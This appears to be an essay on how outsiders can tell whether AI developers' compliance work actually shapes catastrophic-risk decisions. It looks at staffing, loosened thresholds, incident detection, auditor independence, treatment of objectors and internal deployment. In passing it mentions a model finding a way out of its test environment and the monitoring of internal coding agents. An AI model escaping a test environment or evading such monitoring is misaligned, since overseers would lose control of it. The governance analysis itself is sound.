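A compliance team needs people who can tell a hard test from an easy one, and enough computing power to run the hard one. The EU code requires developers to provide computing power, as well as staff, money and information, to the people who manage risk.

A compliance team's refused requests for resources may reveal more than its budget. Prosecutors ask whether a company has turned down such requests, and why. The 2024 edition of their guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, also has them compare the technology a company uses to find market opportunities with the technology it uses to detect risks, which the 2023 edition did not. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be the share of its computing power that goes to safety tests.

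Almost no information about developers' safety staffing is public. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, the Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving totals. Developers could also easily inflate their totals by relabelling engineers who make the product more polite as safety staff. Resignations are harder to disguise, particularly if several experienced testers leave within a few months.

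### The document people use, and what happens to its thresholds

If a developer has both a compliance framework and its own safety policy, outsiders can check which one its published risk assessments follow, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's releases. This is one of the few signs that anyone can check using only public documents. If the assessments never mention the compliance framework, the law probably has little influence over release decisions.

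Lawyers could fake this sign by copying the safety team's conclusions into the legal document's tiers after the company has decided to release. An assessment that used those tiers and was dated before the decision would be much better evidence.

Outsiders can also watch whether a company loosens its thresholds as its models approach them. Stelling and colleagues describe such a case at xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and in August it published a final framework without them. Google DeepMind's third framework dropped an example figure, a doubling in the pace of AI research, from one of its thresholds. It also began to let the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model added little to the risk competitors had already created.

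Such changes can be justified, because early thresholds were partly guesswork. The timing of a change and the explanation for it help show whether the developer learned something or just found the old threshold inconvenient. The EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why each framework has changed. It also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Loosening a threshold a month before that date is more suspicious than loosening it two years before.

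A company can avoid the embarrassment of revising its thresholds by writing vague ones from the start, which it can reinterpret without editing. Unchanged thresholds are therefore informative only when the original wording was precise enough to constrain anyone.

### Who notices when something goes wrong

One sign is whether a company's own monitoring catches a problem before a victim does. This helps show whether safeguards work, as well as whether they exist. OpenAI did poorly on this in July 2026, when Hugging Face caught the intrusion first. Incident reports could easily include who noticed first and how long it took.

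A developer could improve its record by reporting hundreds of trivial problems that its own software caught. Counting only serious incidents would limit this, and so would asking the victims, whose records the developer does not control.

Near misses offer more cases to learn from. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, such as when a model finds a way out of its test environment but does not use it. Refinery and reactor operators had such warnings before their worst accidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* draws on research that ranks safety cultures from "pathological", where people deny problems and blame one another, to "generative". It recommends checking whether a developer looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident.

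The changes a company makes after each near miss are a better sign of whether compliance work affects catastrophic risk than the number of near misses. The number is a poor guide on its own because a rise may mean that the models have become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to report, and a developer that reports none is probably not looking. The public sees little of this information. Even the EU code asks for near-miss data only as part of a report on a serious incident, so the regulator may never learn of a near miss unconnected to one.

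### What auditors can see and who pays them

As in Gujarat, it matters who chooses and pays the people doing the checking. Outsiders should also ask how much time AI testers get, whether they can use the model without its safety filters, and who decides what they may publish.

The Future of Life Institute's survey has the best public data on how independent AI companies' outside testers are. OpenAI said it had no financial ties to three of its testers (the American and British government institutes and the non-profit METR), though it gives testers free credits to run its models. Google DeepMind pays its testers but says payment never depends on their conclusions. Both companies have the final say over what their own model reports include. OpenAI also requires testers to get its approval before publishing findings from pre-release testing. METR has said changes made after one such review did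 not alter its conclusions.

None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated included a promise to let outsiders publish their findings without interference. A developer could therefore grant generous access and still control what becomes public, or hire testers it expects to be lenient. If a tester published a damaging result and the developer still gave it the same or better access to the next model, that would be good evidence of independence.

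### What happens to people who object

If bringing compliance work back to catastrophic risk depends on keeping staff who care about that risk, outsiders should ask where the people who objected to a release are a year later. Compliance probably has some influence if they have been promoted or their objections led to changes, and less if most of them have left, although people also leave for better pay.

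A written policy is weaker evidence. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The index's reviewers found that several companies' conduct did not match their policies, most clearly at Meta, which had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company. Outsiders can also misread individual cases, such as OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers.

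A lack of complaints might mean that staff are content or afraid to speak up. The EU code suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. These would be useful if an outside body ran them and published the results, but a company that ran its own could choose easy questions. Confidential settlements can also hide the worst cases.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that a company cannot install safety culture like an operating system. It describes culture as what makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one. An AI developer could look for similar cases, such as a junior tester who refused to approve a model and was given an extra week for testing.

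### Models used only inside the company

A developer's staff may use a powerful model for weeks before the public sees it. If tests and safeguards start only at public release, they come too late to prevent a loss of control during that period. Compliance work is more likely to address this risk if the company finishes its most important tests before large numbers of staff start using the model.

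OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after broad internal use had begun. It also said that it uses another model to monitor the reasoning and actions of all its standard internal coding agents. That is a real safeguard, but it does not show what outside testers would have found before broad internal use began.

A developer could appear to do better by redefining its terms. The survey distinguishes "broad deployment", meaning normal use by many teams, from "development access", meaning use by specific teams that are testing or improving a model. A company could give access to one team after another and call it all development access. Logs of how many people used the model each day would show whether it was in fact broadly deployed, but only an auditor is likely to see them.

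### Weak signs

Some popular measures are about as likely at a company that wants only the appearance as at one where compliance has real influence:

- **Headcount.** Banks have large anti-money-laundering teams and little proof that they work.
- **Certificates.** The main AI governance credential and the international management standard barely touch loss of control.
- **Training hours.** Diversity training was easy to provide and did little.
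- **Page counts.** AI has made long documents nearly free.
- **Signed pledges.** Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and had not done so.
- **Self-reported completion.** Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its framework, OpenAI that the work was in progress, and Anthropic that it had done most of it. Reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework the lowest grade of the three.

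The absence of these measures is more informative than their presence. A frontier developer with no compliance staff has almost certainly not built a serious compliance function.

### How published indicator sets compare

Four published sets overlap with the ten signs, but their authors wrote them for different purposes and rely on different evidence.

| Indicator set | Main evidence | Most useful for | Main weakness |
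|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Justice | What prosecutors learn in an investigation | Stopped deals, refused budgets, board access | Not designed for AI |
| European Commission | Documents and reports that developers give the regulator | Separation of duties, computing power, changelogs | The public sees only summaries |
| Stelling and colleagues | Published safety frameworks | Changes in wording, board committees, audits | Cannot show whether companies do what they wrote |
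| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, news reports and a company survey | Testers' independence, treatment of objectors, internal use | Cannot verify what companies claim |

The Justice Department's questions come closest to the ten signs because they concern what a company did as well as what it wrote. Prosecutors can demand internal records, but they usually get involved after the misconduct, which is a serious drawback when the risk is catastrophic.

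The two ratings of AI developers cover the present but rest on less evidence. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for a version of its policy that it has since replaced, and OpenAI scored 33%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by copying one another. The scores also fit the mixed view. The best existing provisions would earn 74% on securing models against theft and 40% on safeguards against misuse. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

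High scores may be easiest to get for companies that will seldom have to act on their frameworks. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One of them, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, came third overall, though SaferAI had helped write its framework.

The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and none scored above a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that only five of the nine answered the survey. The institute admits that it cannot see how much companies spend on protecting their model weights and its method may undervalue safety culture. It ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta narrowly ahead, mainly because Meta had made more explicit written commitments.

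Neither rating has shown that high scorers are safer. Stelling and colleagues say they would have to assume a link between a better framework and lower risk. There have been too few serious incidents to test that link.

### What happens once companies know which signs count

A sign loses value when companies learn that others are watching it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Suppose companies whose compliance is for show learn that outsiders admire delays and start staging them. If the share of these companies with an apparent delay rises from 8% to 30%, seeing a delay raises the estimate of real influence from 50% to only 57%, rather than 83%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that ratings like theirs may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

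Some gaming of these signs does little harm, since a developer that delays releasing a dangerous model for six weeks to impress journalists has still delayed it. But if a regulator treats a high number of near misses as a failure, staff will stop reporting them, and the company will lose important warnings. It is safer to treat these signs as reasons to ask questions than as targets to reward.

Regulators would do better to publish their criteria and choose at random which records to inspect. If the criteria were secret, companies would not know what to improve, and a court might reasonably object. With random inspection, a developer would know that an auditor might ask about any objection, refused budget request or late test from the past year, but not which one. It could prepare by keeping good records of all of them. It could also invent a consistent set of false records, but that would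 be much harder and would expose the people involved to far worse penalties.

Researchers could also watch the work. Deng and colleagues found that only three of 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes people doing their jobs. Someone who sat in on a dozen release meetings would soon learn whether anyone waits for the compliance officer's answer. People might behave better while being observed, but they would find it hard to keep that up for a year.
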